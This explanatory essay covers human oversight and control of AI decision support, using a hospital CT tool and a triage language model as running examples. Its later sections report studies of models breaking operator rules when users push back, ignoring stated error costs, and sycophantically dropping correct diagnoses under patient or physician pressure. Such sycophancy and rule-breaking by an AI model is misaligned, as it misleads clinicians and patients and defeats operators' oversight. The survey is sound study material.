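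*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) names this practice by analogy with greenwashing and points out that the law has sometimes rewarded it. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim that there was a "human in the loop" without saying what that person did. The SCHUFA ruling has made it harder to avoid obligations under the GDPR this way, at least where lenders draw strongly on a score.

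Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". In a robot, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. Decision support usually has no such return path, so a radiologist's rejections don't change the CT tool unless someone at the hospital collects and acts on them.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative to either abandoning human oversight and leaving decisions to algorithms, or banning algorithms altogether. It has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. The agency may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. It must also provide evidence that its proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification,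 and cannot use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

The proposal reverses the burden of proof. Under most of the policies in the survey, a hospital could install the CT tool and point to its radiologists as the safeguard. Under Green's rule, it would first have to show that radiologists who use the tool catch its errors, perhaps by testing them on old scans that the tool got wrong. But a test before adoption covers only the tool, staff and scanners as they were at the time, so the hospital would still need a way to notice later changes.

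### Control and oversight as separate jobs

Manheim and Homewood warn against confusing control with oversight. They reserve "control" for operational measures that people set up before a system runs, or apply while it runs, to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for policy and governance or for work done after the event. Oversight can find failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent the next one.

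In the CT department, the off switch, the threshold and a rule that keeps children's scans away from the tool are all means of control. A monthly audit and a court's power to award damages are forms of oversight. Manheim and Homewood also classify testing before installation as oversight, because a test can find a problem but someone has to use a control, such as changing the threshold, to fix it. An organisation that audits the tool well but has no way to change it would find failures without being able to prevent them.

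The radiologist is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood discuss a factory where a person inspects the products at the end of an automated line. Managers can treat the inspector as part of the production system, and so as a form of control, or as an outside check on it. The choice is partly about how managers label the inspector, but it also affects what they have to prove. A hospital that counts its radiologists as part of the system should test them together with the tool, while one that counts them as an outside check has to show how many of the tool's errors they find.

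A hospital that confuses the two may say its tool is "under control" because a committee reviews the errors every quarter, although the committee can't stop an error as it happens. Another hospital may have a radiologist approve every output but never check whether the approvals catch any errors. Manheim and Homewood describe this kind of approval as a veneer over an automated process.

Manheim and Homewood therefore want organisations to document the risk each measure addresses, when it takes effect, what people do, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. Without this documentation, outsiders cannot distinguish a real safeguard from "safety-washing". If an organisation has no better metric, they suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a hospital audits half its scans, finds 60% of the tool's errors in them and corrects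 80% of the errors it finds. It has dealt with 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%, of the errors, so reporting only the 80% to a committee would give a misleading impression.

### Three levels of oversight

Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, to include a radiologist correcting a single report. They argue that an organisation usually needs at least three levels of oversight. The table shows how these would work with the CT tool.

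| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Radiologist on duty | Senior radiologists, safety team, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they look at | One scan, its flag and the patient's notes | Alert rates, clusters of disagreement, technical faults, reporting times | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims |
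| When | During each case | Every week or month, and after an incident or update | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Correct the report, ask a colleague, alert the stroke team | Recalibrate or retrain the model, change local procedures, suspend the tool | Order retraining, restrict the tool's use, withdraw its certification |
| How it can fail | Automation bias, alert fatigue, lack of time | Nobody feels responsible, or averages hide serious errors | Rules lag behind practice, or reports arrive late |

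Systemic oversight can find faults that even a perfect radiologist would miss. Suppose the tool normally catches 90% of bleeds, and 50 patients a month have one. A software update on the scanners then makes the images slightly smoother, and the tool catches only 78%. Twenty radiologists share the work equally, read every scan carefully whether or not the tool flagged it, and find every bleed.

Before the update, each radiologist came across an unflagged bleed about once every four months, compared with about once every two months now. No radiologist could tell from that difference that the tool had changed, since everyone knows it misses some bleeds. Across the whole department, though, unflagged bleeds have risen from about five a month to 11. If the tool still caught 90% of bleeds, there would be 11 or more unflagged bleeds in fewer than one month in 100.

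All the reports are correct, so a second radiologist would have nothing to overrule. The harm comes from the delay, because the tool no longer moves these patients up the worklist. A senior radiologist who compares the flags with the signed reports every month can see the problem, ask which scanners the scans came from, and have the tool suspended for those scanners. Breaking the same comparison down by sex or age group could show that the tool serves one group worse than another.

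But the 11 patients have already waited by the time anyone counts them. A monthly total can also hide a fault that affects a few patients badly, and staff may get used to a high number if it rises slowly. The comparison is impossible if the hospital's software records only the scans that the tool flagged. Systemic oversight therefore can't replace the radiologist, who is still the only person able to help the current patient.

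A hospital can suspend the tool but usually can't retrain a vendor's model. If the same update has reached 200 hospitals, a regulator can require the vendor to correct or withdraw the model, but this depends on several of the hospitals reporting what they find. Gaube and colleagues therefore let each level pass information to the others, so that a radiologist's complaint can start a departmental review, which can lead to a regulator's order.

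### Should the organisation restrict discretion?

These levels add to the radiologist's work without taking away any freedom to decide. Some supporters of the organisational view would go further. They argue that if a tested formula predicts better than the people who use it, the organisation should require them to follow it, except in narrowly defined cases.

The argument goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared two ways of combining facts about a person. A clinician can weigh them in their head, or a formula can combine them according to how often they had led to each outcome. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods at predicting, for example, who would succeed in training or commit another crime. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

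By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, there were nearly 100 comparisons, almost all with the same result. In one of their examples, clinicians used a personality test to classify psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic. On average they were right about 62% of the time, and the best clinician reached 67%. A simple rule that added and subtracted five of the test's scores reached 70%.

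They gave several reasons for this. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas a tired clinician may not. The formula also weights each fact by how well it has predicted the outcome. Clinicians often never learn what happened to the people they assessed, so they can become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. The formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the person knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The person is sure of this fact, it almost settles the question, and the formula doesn't include it. Broken legs are also so rare that a formula based on past cinema visits could hardly have accounted for them.

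Similarly, a CT tool may flag a bright area as blood when the radiologist knows that it is contrast dye left over from a procedure an hour ago. Knowing this is very different from having a vague feeling that the scan looks fine. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula tend to see too many exceptions to it.

Overruling a yes-or-no prediction either corrects an error or creates one. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, overruling helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases that people choose to overrule. A formula that is right 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, so people have to pick out cases in which it fails more than five times as often as usual. A known broken leg is one of the few things that would let them do so.

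An organisation could make it a policy that staff who overrule a score must name a specific fact that the model lacks, and not just a general impression. If the same fact kept coming up, the operator could add it to the model or write a rule for it. For example, a hospital that often saw false flags caused by contrast dye could stop sending scans that use the dye to the tool, so radiologists would no longer have to overrule those flags.

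However, the argument depends on the formula being better than the people, and a hospital can't assume this about its CT tool. The radiologists in Birmingham rarely raised a false alarm even without their tool. Radiologists also see the whole image and the referral notes, whereas the clinicians in the personality study had to work from the same test scores as the rule. The case for restriction is stronger in lending or parole, where officials make predictions from facts in a file and may wait years to learn whether they were right.

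Green does not support such a restriction for governments. He accepts that the public wants officials to treat everyone alike, but says it also wants them to respond to individual circumstances, and that a fixed rule can't adapt to situations its makers did not foresee.

### Tracking and tracing

An organisation that limits what its staff can decide also has to settle who answers for the results. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and nobody is properly responsible for it. The theory of meaningful human control, which came out of debates about autonomous weapons, is meant to prevent such gaps. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains the two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider necessary for such control, both of which apply to the people and the AI together.

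The tracking condition requires this combined system to respond to the moral reasons relevant to the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and stay still when only the humidity changes. In the CT department, the order of the worklist should change with the urgency of the patients' conditions. If the order also changes with the make of the scanner, the system is partly tracking something morally irrelevant.

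The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. A hospital can fail to meet this condition even if its staff are very capable. The informatics engineer may understand the threshold without knowing what an hour's delay does to a patient with a bleed. The radiologist knows what the delay does but has never heard of the threshold. The hospital then fails because neither of them has both kinds of knowledge, even though together they have all that is needed.

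Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. A hospital could satisfy both through careful design and good management, or violate both even if a radiologist signs every report. The theory therefore fits the organisational view well, but it is hard to apply. People disagree about which reasons matter, and the conditions include no rule for weighing a stroke patient's urgency against the long wait of someone with a suspected tumour.

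### Matching responsibility to power

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the theory into four properties that designers can work towards. One is that an organisation should use moral as well as technical criteria to define where the system may operate. A hospital might decide, for example, not to use the CT tool on children even though it works well on their scans. Another is that the people and the AI should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities.

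Another property concerns the balance between responsibility and power, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems. It amounts to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority to control ≤ ability to control

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. This ability includes skill, tools and time. A manager with the final say over whom to hire doesn't have enough ability to control the decision if they only sign the AI's list without taking part in the assessment.

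Suppose a hospital's policy makes the night radiologist responsible for every delayed diagnosis. The radiologist has the authority to open any scan but has time for only 40 of the 60 on the list, so their responsibility exceeds their ability. On this account, the hospital can't leave the staffing as it is and blame the radiologist. It must either hire a second radiologist or accept responsibility for the delays that one radiologist could not prevent.

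The last property is a link in both directions between people's decisions and the system's actions. When someone makes a decision with moral consequences, such as raising the threshold, they should know at the time that they are responsible for it. When the system harms a patient, investigators should be able to trace the harm to the decisions that led to it. If the hospital logs who changed the threshold and why, an investigator might trace a missed bleed to a budget meeting. The link alone doesn't show that anyone in the meeting did wrong, but without it investigators would probably look no further than the radiologist.

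### What the person in the loop can change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe these arrangements mathematically using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can stop at certain points, ask an outside source a question, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if the answer can affect which results remain possible, and the option to halt the program doesn't count.

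There are three main types of arrangement, which differ in how many questions the person has to answer. In trivial monitoring, the person gets no real questions and can only let the program finish or stop it. In endpoint action, the person answers exactly one question, at the end, and the answer becomes the result. In involved interaction, the person answers more than one question, and there may be no fixed limit.

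If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver is only monitoring. If it offers several routes and the driver chooses one, that is endpoint action. In involved interaction, the driver also answers questions during planning about when to leave, where to stop and what matters most. In theory, a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one list at the end. The two designs may be mathematically equivalent, but the list would have 2²⁰ entries, more than a million, which is too many for a driver to use.

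The CT tool's flag leads to an endpoint action, because the radiologist's report is the result. A radiologist who signs whatever the tool suggests has returned to trivial monitoring, even though the screen and the policy have not changed. An involved version of the tool might prompt the radiologist to say whether the patient has had a recent procedure, recalculate the score, and then prompt for information about a particular bright area. This would let the radiologist enter a broken leg before the tool produced its final output.

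Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of such arrangements into five groups. The machine may produce errors or receive inputs its makers did not expect. The workflow may leave a person too little time or power. The interface may be confusing, or the training inadequate. The person may be biased, tired or afraid to object. The last group is outside pressures, such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. Only one of the five groups concerns the reviewer's own failings, yet investigators often describe the result as "human error".

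Their main example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car was not a decision support system, but the case shows how the person nearest to the machine can get the blame. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and spent most of that time misclassifying them. It warned the employee in the driving seat only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes without needing to intervene. Investigators also criticised the company's safety culture, but criminal liability fell on the employee.

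Chiodo and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision, so that a faulty system can stay in use. They accept that reviewers who are malicious or seriously negligent are at fault, but argue that the designer and the employer determine most of the conditions under which a reviewer fails.

They recommend more involved interaction where possible, but see a trade-off. Each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so the process becomes easier to explain, but responsibility becomes harder to assign because the result depends on a long exchange between person and machine. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong. If the software is locked and the hospital has recorded every answer, an investigator can change one answer, run the program again and see whether the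 result differs. This won't show how the radiologist would have answered later questions in the changed case, but it could rule out many supposed causes.

Chiodo and colleagues draw on British asbestos law to deal with cases in which nobody can identify the cause. In 2006 the House of Lords considered workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure at several employers. It made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for, although nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them. A court could similarly divide the cost of a missed bleed between the vendor, the hospital and the radiologist. It would need some measure of each one's contribution, but software errors have no obvious equivalent of years of exposure.

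### Fewer options and the feeling of responsibility

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether staff whose organisation restricts their options still feel responsible for what happens. The 274 participants each watched over a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second flight videos. Each flight included a critical situation, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

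A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving participants with one, two, four or all six to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly. People with one action also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. The abstract reports the same for the system's responsibility, but the detailed results show a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

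Restricting people's options made their decisions more accurate only when it left them a single action. People with two or four options did not choose significantly better than people with all six. An organisation that removed only some options, hoping to improve results while its staff still felt responsible, would therefore not have gained significant accuracy here. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone.

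Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice is left. But in the last flight, where nobody in any group could have prevented the crash, people who could choose between two useless actions felt more responsible for it than people who had only one. This suggests that an organisation could make its staff feel responsible for failures they can't prevent just by giving them a second useless option. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", and say it would be unreasonable to hold people responsible when the AI leaves them one suitable option and one unsuitable one.

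The participants were not experienced overseers, and no real drone crashed. A radiologist with years of training and a professional licence might feel responsible even with a single option. The study also measured only how responsible people felt, and a court might decide who was responsible on other grounds.

### Organisations have interests too

The organisational view gives more power to institutions that may not want to use it well. A hospital that has paid for a CT tool wants it to shorten reporting times, and a bank may prefer a threshold that brings in more profitable loans. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Manheim and Homewood note that companies have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them. Systemic oversight is therefore reliable only if the people who commission the audits are honest.

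An employee with discretion can act as a check on the organisation's control. Suppose a bank raises its score threshold for loans and begins to refuse reliable borrowers from one district. A loan officer who is free to overrule the score can lend to them anyway and report the problem, while one who has to follow it can only report the problem. People with unusual circumstances lose most from such a rule, because nobody wrote it with them in mind.

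An organisation that removes staff discretion also loses information. Gaube and colleagues list clusters of overrides among the signals that should prompt a systemic review. If staff can't overrule the tool, those clusters disappear from the records, and the tool may appear to have improved. The organisation could ask staff to record their disagreement without acting on it, but busy staff would probably soon stop filling in a form that has no effect.

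Defenders of the organisational view can answer that discretion is a weak check on an employer who controls the reviewer's hours, workload and career, and who can forbid changes, as some managers did in the Polish job centres. Green's public approval stage is meant to put the check outside the agency, where managers can't remove it. Private hospitals and banks have no equivalent, so they depend on regulators and outside auditors. Manheim and Homewood also favour external review, and see a strong public interest in preventing companies from keeping their accidents secret. But an outside auditor of the CT tool would still want to know when the radiologists had disagreed with it, and would learn more if they had been free to disagree.

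## Whether systems respond to steering as asked

Every view so far assumes that changing a system's settings changes its behavior. This is guaranteed for a threshold, because the software only compares two numbers, but a language model may not follow its written instructions.

Suppose the hospital adds a language model to its emergency department. The model reads the triage nurse's notes on each new patient and recommends an urgency level from 1 to 10. The nurse sets the final level and can type questions or objections to the model. The informatics team writes the model's standing instructions, such as to treat a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The team controls this tool only if the recommended levels follow those instructions.

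### Reachability in control theory

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, had a precise definition of controllability long before language models existed. It describes a system by its state and the inputs that can alter it. A state is reachable from a starting point if some sequence of inputs leads to it. In the simplest case, a system is controllable if every state is reachable from every starting point. Unlike the ISO/IEC conditions, which concern whether a system carries out instructions, this definition concerns which states the available instructions can bring it to.

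Take a trolley on a track, and count time in steps of one second:

new position = position + speed

new speed = speed + push

A trolley is at rest at position 0, and an engineer wants it at rest at position 5. A push of 5 sets it moving, and a push of −5 one step later stops it as it arrives. Two pushes of the right size can take the trolley from any position and speed to any other, so it is controllable. If the engineer added a second trolley that the pushes didn't affect, the pair would not be controllable. For linear rules like these, engineers can check controllability with a short matrix calculation, without moving the trolleys.

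Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, because its rules are far from linear and involve billions of numbers. The alternative is to treat the model as a black box, send it many inputs and record the outputs.

### Estimating what a model can be made to do

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) worked out how many inputs such a test needs in *GenCtrl*. They treat a conversation as a control process that begins with a starting text, here the nurse's notes. The control input is whatever the person types next, and the measured output is a number or category that software reads off the response, here the urgency level. The reachable set contains every level that some available input can produce from one starting text. The controllable set contains the levels reachable from nearly all starting texts.

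The method makes two simplifications. It divides a continuous output, such as a score between 0 and 1, into a finite number of bins, and it is guaranteed to find an output only if that output occurs with at least a minimum probability, p.

The first bound gives the number of samples, m, that the team needs from each starting text. N is the number of possible outputs, and δ_R is the accepted chance of overlooking one of them:

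m ≥ the larger of N and log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p)

If a level, such as level 7, comes up in at least 5% of responses, the chance that it is absent from m responses is at most 0.95^m. There are ten levels, so the chance of missing at least one that common is at most 10 × 0.95^m. The team needs this bound to be no larger than δ_R, which takes 194 samples when δ_R is 0.0005.

The second bound gives the number of starting texts, k. The team keeps only the levels that turned up from every starting text it tried. A level that few texts can reach might survive by luck, so k has to be large enough to make this unlikely:

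k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here α is the share of starting texts that may fail to reach a level, ε limits how much of the final set may be wrongly included, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With α at 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, the team needs 57 starting texts. At 194 queries per text, the whole test takes about 11,000 queries. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C) × (1 − δ_R)^k = 0.95 × 0.9995^57, or about 92%.

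That is affordable for a hospital, but the standard is less strict than it looks. If the team requests each of the ten levels equally often, and the system produces one of them only half the times it is requested and never otherwise, that level appears in 5% of responses and still counts as reachable. An α of 0.1 also allows one patient in ten to fall outside the guarantee. To reduce that to one in 100 at the same confidence, the team would need 597 starting texts and 238 samples from each, or about 142,000 queries.

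A model can also be able to produce every level without producing the one requested. For example, a model that output 9 whenever it was asked for 2, and 2 whenever it was asked for 9, could still have every level in its controllable set. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately, as the average gap between the requested and actual output.

### Formality on request

In their main experiment, they asked three small language models for a short story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and another program scored the result. If the score was off, an automatic reply gave the requested and actual values and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The conversation went on for up to five turns. The starting texts were ordinary conversation openings unrelated to formality.

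With five worked examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Without examples, none of the three could, and all leaned towards formal writing. Feedback did not steadily bring the stories closer to the target, and the models often overshot it even though each reply contained both numbers.

Larger versions of Qwen reached more of the range, but their faithfulness improved little beyond about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With no examples and one turn, the version with 14 billion parameters still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Picking values at random would miss by 0.33. (*GenCtrl* gives the number of turns for this test as one in a figure caption and five in the main text. If five is right, the result is worse.)

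Success on one task predicted little about success on another. Given examples, Qwen3-4B produced odd and even numbers perfectly on request, but when Cheng and colleagues asked for sentences with a given average word length, it could reliably reach only 7% of the range. The guarantees also hold only for the inputs, starting texts and measurement that the tester chose.

The experiment used small models and simple tasks, and few users care whether a story scores 0.4 or 0.6 for formality. It shows that nobody should assume control without testing for it, but it is weak evidence of how well a large commercial model would follow a hospital's instructions.

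### When the operator and the user disagree

Larger models usually follow the operator, even when a user asks for the opposite. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user's request. In one kind of test, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks for it. On average, the models followed the operator's rule 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time, and an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 60.4%. When the user's request was compatible with the rule, the average success rate was 96.6%, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than an inability to do the task.

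Models were good at staying on permitted topics and stances (93.8%), but much worse at including specified details from a record in their answer when the user's request worked against it (68.7%). The second result is more worrying for decision support. If the informatics team tells the triage model always to list missing test results, and a hurried nurse asks for just the number, the nurse may not be warned that it rests on incomplete data.

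The wording of the rule also mattered. On matched tests, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. It fell to 85.0% with a stricter version, but that version was harder to pass because it also required a scripted refusal. McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a security company with an interest in such weaknesses, but their tests mostly check concrete things such as whether a forbidden word appears.

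*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found no common rule among eight models for resolving conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. An operator who switches to another model could therefore find that it follows the user's instructions over the same system prompt. The test covered only formatting, wording and style.

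Newer models still have trouble with longer tasks. *BizAgentBench* (2026) sets business tasks with required steps and protected data. Claude Opus 5 fully succeeded in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in only two of 50 runs, so most of its failures came from not achieving the goal rather than from disobedience. GPT-6 Sol was also inconsistent, and its success rate fell to 40.0% on the measure that covers three repeated runs.

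An instruction can also change properties it doesn't mention. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) describes such side effects between properties of a text, such as reading difficulty and formality. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested value but produced about as many side effects as smaller and older ones. If the hospital asks its triage model to use plainer language for families, the team should check that the urgency levels haven't changed.

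### Stating priorities in words

For a triage tool, the most important instruction is how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested whether 18 model configurations follow it. In one query, they asked a model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they stated in ordinary language how much worse one error was than the other, then asked for a recommendation. From the two sets of answers, they could work out the threshold the model had in effect used and convert it back into a cost ratio with the cost formula.

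GPT-5.4 stayed close to the requested ratio across most of the range, even with little or no reasoning before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the requested ratio was extreme. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, with reasoning off or at its minimum, hardly moved. An operator who wrote "ten times as bad" would therefore get roughly that policy from GPT-5.4, a milder one from the Claude models, and almost no change from the others.

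A system's default policy can be poor. In an earlier test by other researchers, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues could not test the service, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on. GPT-5-mini ranked patients by urgency very well. When the instructions gave missed emergencies five or ten times as much weight, the share of emergencies sent to hospital rose by roughly 50% with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the danger therefore seems to have come from an unstated bias against referral, which an operator could have corrected with one sentence of instructions. The 50% figure should be treated with some caution because the 64 emergencies appear to be variations on only four written cases.

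Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, found a bleaker result in four older open models. They gave each model the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. Their mirror test raises the weight of a miss from twice to 20 times that of a false alarm, which should produce more "high" answers. It then raises the weight of a false alarm from twice to 20 times that of a miss, which should produce fewer. They phrased the instruction in three equivalent ways, giving 12 combinations of model and phrasing.

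Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. These were the two larger models with the original phrasing, and both models failed with every other phrasing. In most of the failed combinations, a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it described, as if the models had responded to the number and ignored what it referred to. When the instruction called a missed diagnosis "more serious than an unnecessary alert", one of the two larger models gave fewer warnings as the stated seriousness of a missed diagnosis increased.

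Liu and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity encoded both the patient's risk and which error the instruction treated as worse. The models had therefore registered the instruction but mostly failed to apply it correctly. A model that accurately repeats the hospital's policy when asked may still not be applying it.

The two studies are compatible because Yamin and colleagues used newer models, most of which at least shifted in the direction the instruction asked for. They got similar results when they stated the priority as a probability threshold instead of a cost ratio. But they did not report nearly as wide a range of rewordings as the one the older models failed on, so it is still uncertain how much a hospital's exact wording matters with current models.

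The hospital can avoid the problem by asking the model only for a probability and applying the threshold with ordinary software. Most of the probabilities in the triage study were poorly calibrated, so Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a modest sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its estimates and patient outcomes stays stable.

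### A tool that gives any answer

Suppose the informatics team runs the 11,000-query test on urgency levels and finds that a nurse can get the tool to give every level from 1 to 10 for nearly every patient. This would be complete success in control theory, but the tool would be useless in an emergency department because a doctor who saw a 9 would learn only what the nurse had typed, and nothing about the patient.

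Cheng and colleagues chose tasks in which the user is entitled to any result. An informal story, for example, wrongs nobody. Advice is different because it has to depend on something the user does not choose, just as a thermometer's reading has to depend on the temperature. If users could set the reading with a dial, the thermometer would be perfectly controllable but useless for measuring temperature.

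The triage recommendation depends on an estimate of the patient's risk and a policy for weighing errors. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of needing emergency care. The tool should recommend emergency care if the policy treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it treats the two errors as equally bad. A hospital may reasonably choose either policy, so the recommendation should change with the policy. But if the nurse types "I'm sure it's nothing" and the tool lowers its estimate from 20% to 5%, the estimate has changed without any new information about the patient.

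The nurse's opinion is itself evidence, because the nurse has seen the patient and the model hasn't. If somebody else is going to use the model's estimate, it should take that opinion into account. But when the nurse is the one deciding, the opinion is already in the decision. If the model lowers its estimate to match, and the nurse takes the lower estimate as confirmation, the nurse counts the same opinion twice. It is better for the nurse to tell the model what prompted the opinion, for instance that the patient's chest pain began after a fall, because the model can use that fact.

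### Giving in to the user

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This responsiveness is misplaced in decision support, because a sycophantic model may follow a user's every wish, which makes its advice unreliable.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured whether models give in to a patient's pressure during medical diagnosis. They gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked for a ranked list of five diagnoses for each. A simulated patient, played by another model, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms or test results. Because the evidence never changed, any move towards the patient's belief was a response to pressure.

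On average, the models adopted the wrong belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the correct diagnosis. In a further 19.5% of conversations, they switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had proposed. Some models accepted diseases the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

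When patients only expressed mild doubt, without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, more often than for most of the patients who argued for a specific disease. Neutral follow-up questions had much less effect on most models. After mild doubt, the models abandoned even diagnoses they had given the highest confidence rating, in 26.7% to 93.5% of conversations depending on the model.

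The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted a plausible wrong belief least often, in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, but each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on exam-style cases under this kind of pressure. Medical training also helped. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma trained on medical material, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of these conversations, compared with 79.2% for the original Gemma.

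Real patients may argue differently from simulated ones, and Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' intermediate reasoning, which might have changed the results in either direction. The simulated patients were also laypeople, whereas users of decision support systems are often professionals, which probably makes the problem worse. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that the odds of a model agreeing with a false medical claim were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. If a model agreed with 5% of false claims from laypeople, it would agree with about 12% of those from users claiming to be physicians. This deference is a problem even though doctors are right more often than patients, because a doctor mainly needs a second opinion when the first one is wrong.

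Larger models resist pressure better, but they still sometimes yield to it. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) pressed 20 model configurations with false claims about patients' records, and even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally accepted them. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which medical image models went against the visual evidence when a user pressured them or claimed authority. The head CT tool avoids this problem because it has no chat window. Adding one so that radiologists could discuss the flags would make the tool more pleasant to use, but might make its second opinion less valuable.

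Users may not notice when a model is giving in to them. *SWAY* (2026) cites studies in which agreeable models made people more confident in their position without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. A nurse who argues a model down from 8 to 4 may feel more in control than one whose model stayed at 8, despite having received less help.

### What should yield, and to whom

A well-controlled advisory tool therefore has to respond to some inputs and resist others. For the triage model, a hospital might draw the lines like this:

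| Part of the advice | What should change it | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Length, wording and layout | A request from the nurse or the informatics team | Nothing in particular |
| Required warnings and missing facts | The informatics team's standing instructions | A nurse's request to leave them out |
| Priorities and threshold | A decision by the hospital that applies to all similar patients | A wish about one patient |
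| Estimated probability | New or corrected facts about the patient | Doubt, repetition or the user's job title |

The limit on adjusting priorities is the easiest to get wrong. A nurse who could set the cost ratio for each patient could get almost any recommendation without changing the estimate. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the ratio before the patient arrives. A nurse who disagrees about one patient can then overrule the recommendation, and the record will show a disagreement instead of an altered score.

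The model usually cannot check facts that users enter. A nurse who types that a patient's oxygen level is 98% may have misread the monitor, or may want the patient to get a lower risk estimate. The model should normally accept the figure, since it would be useless if it refused corrections, but the software can record who entered the figure and show the estimate before and after the change.

### Tests for one deployment

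Published averages cannot show whether this hospital's tool responds to steering as asked, because results vary with the model, the task and the wording. The team has to test its own combination of the three on its own cases.

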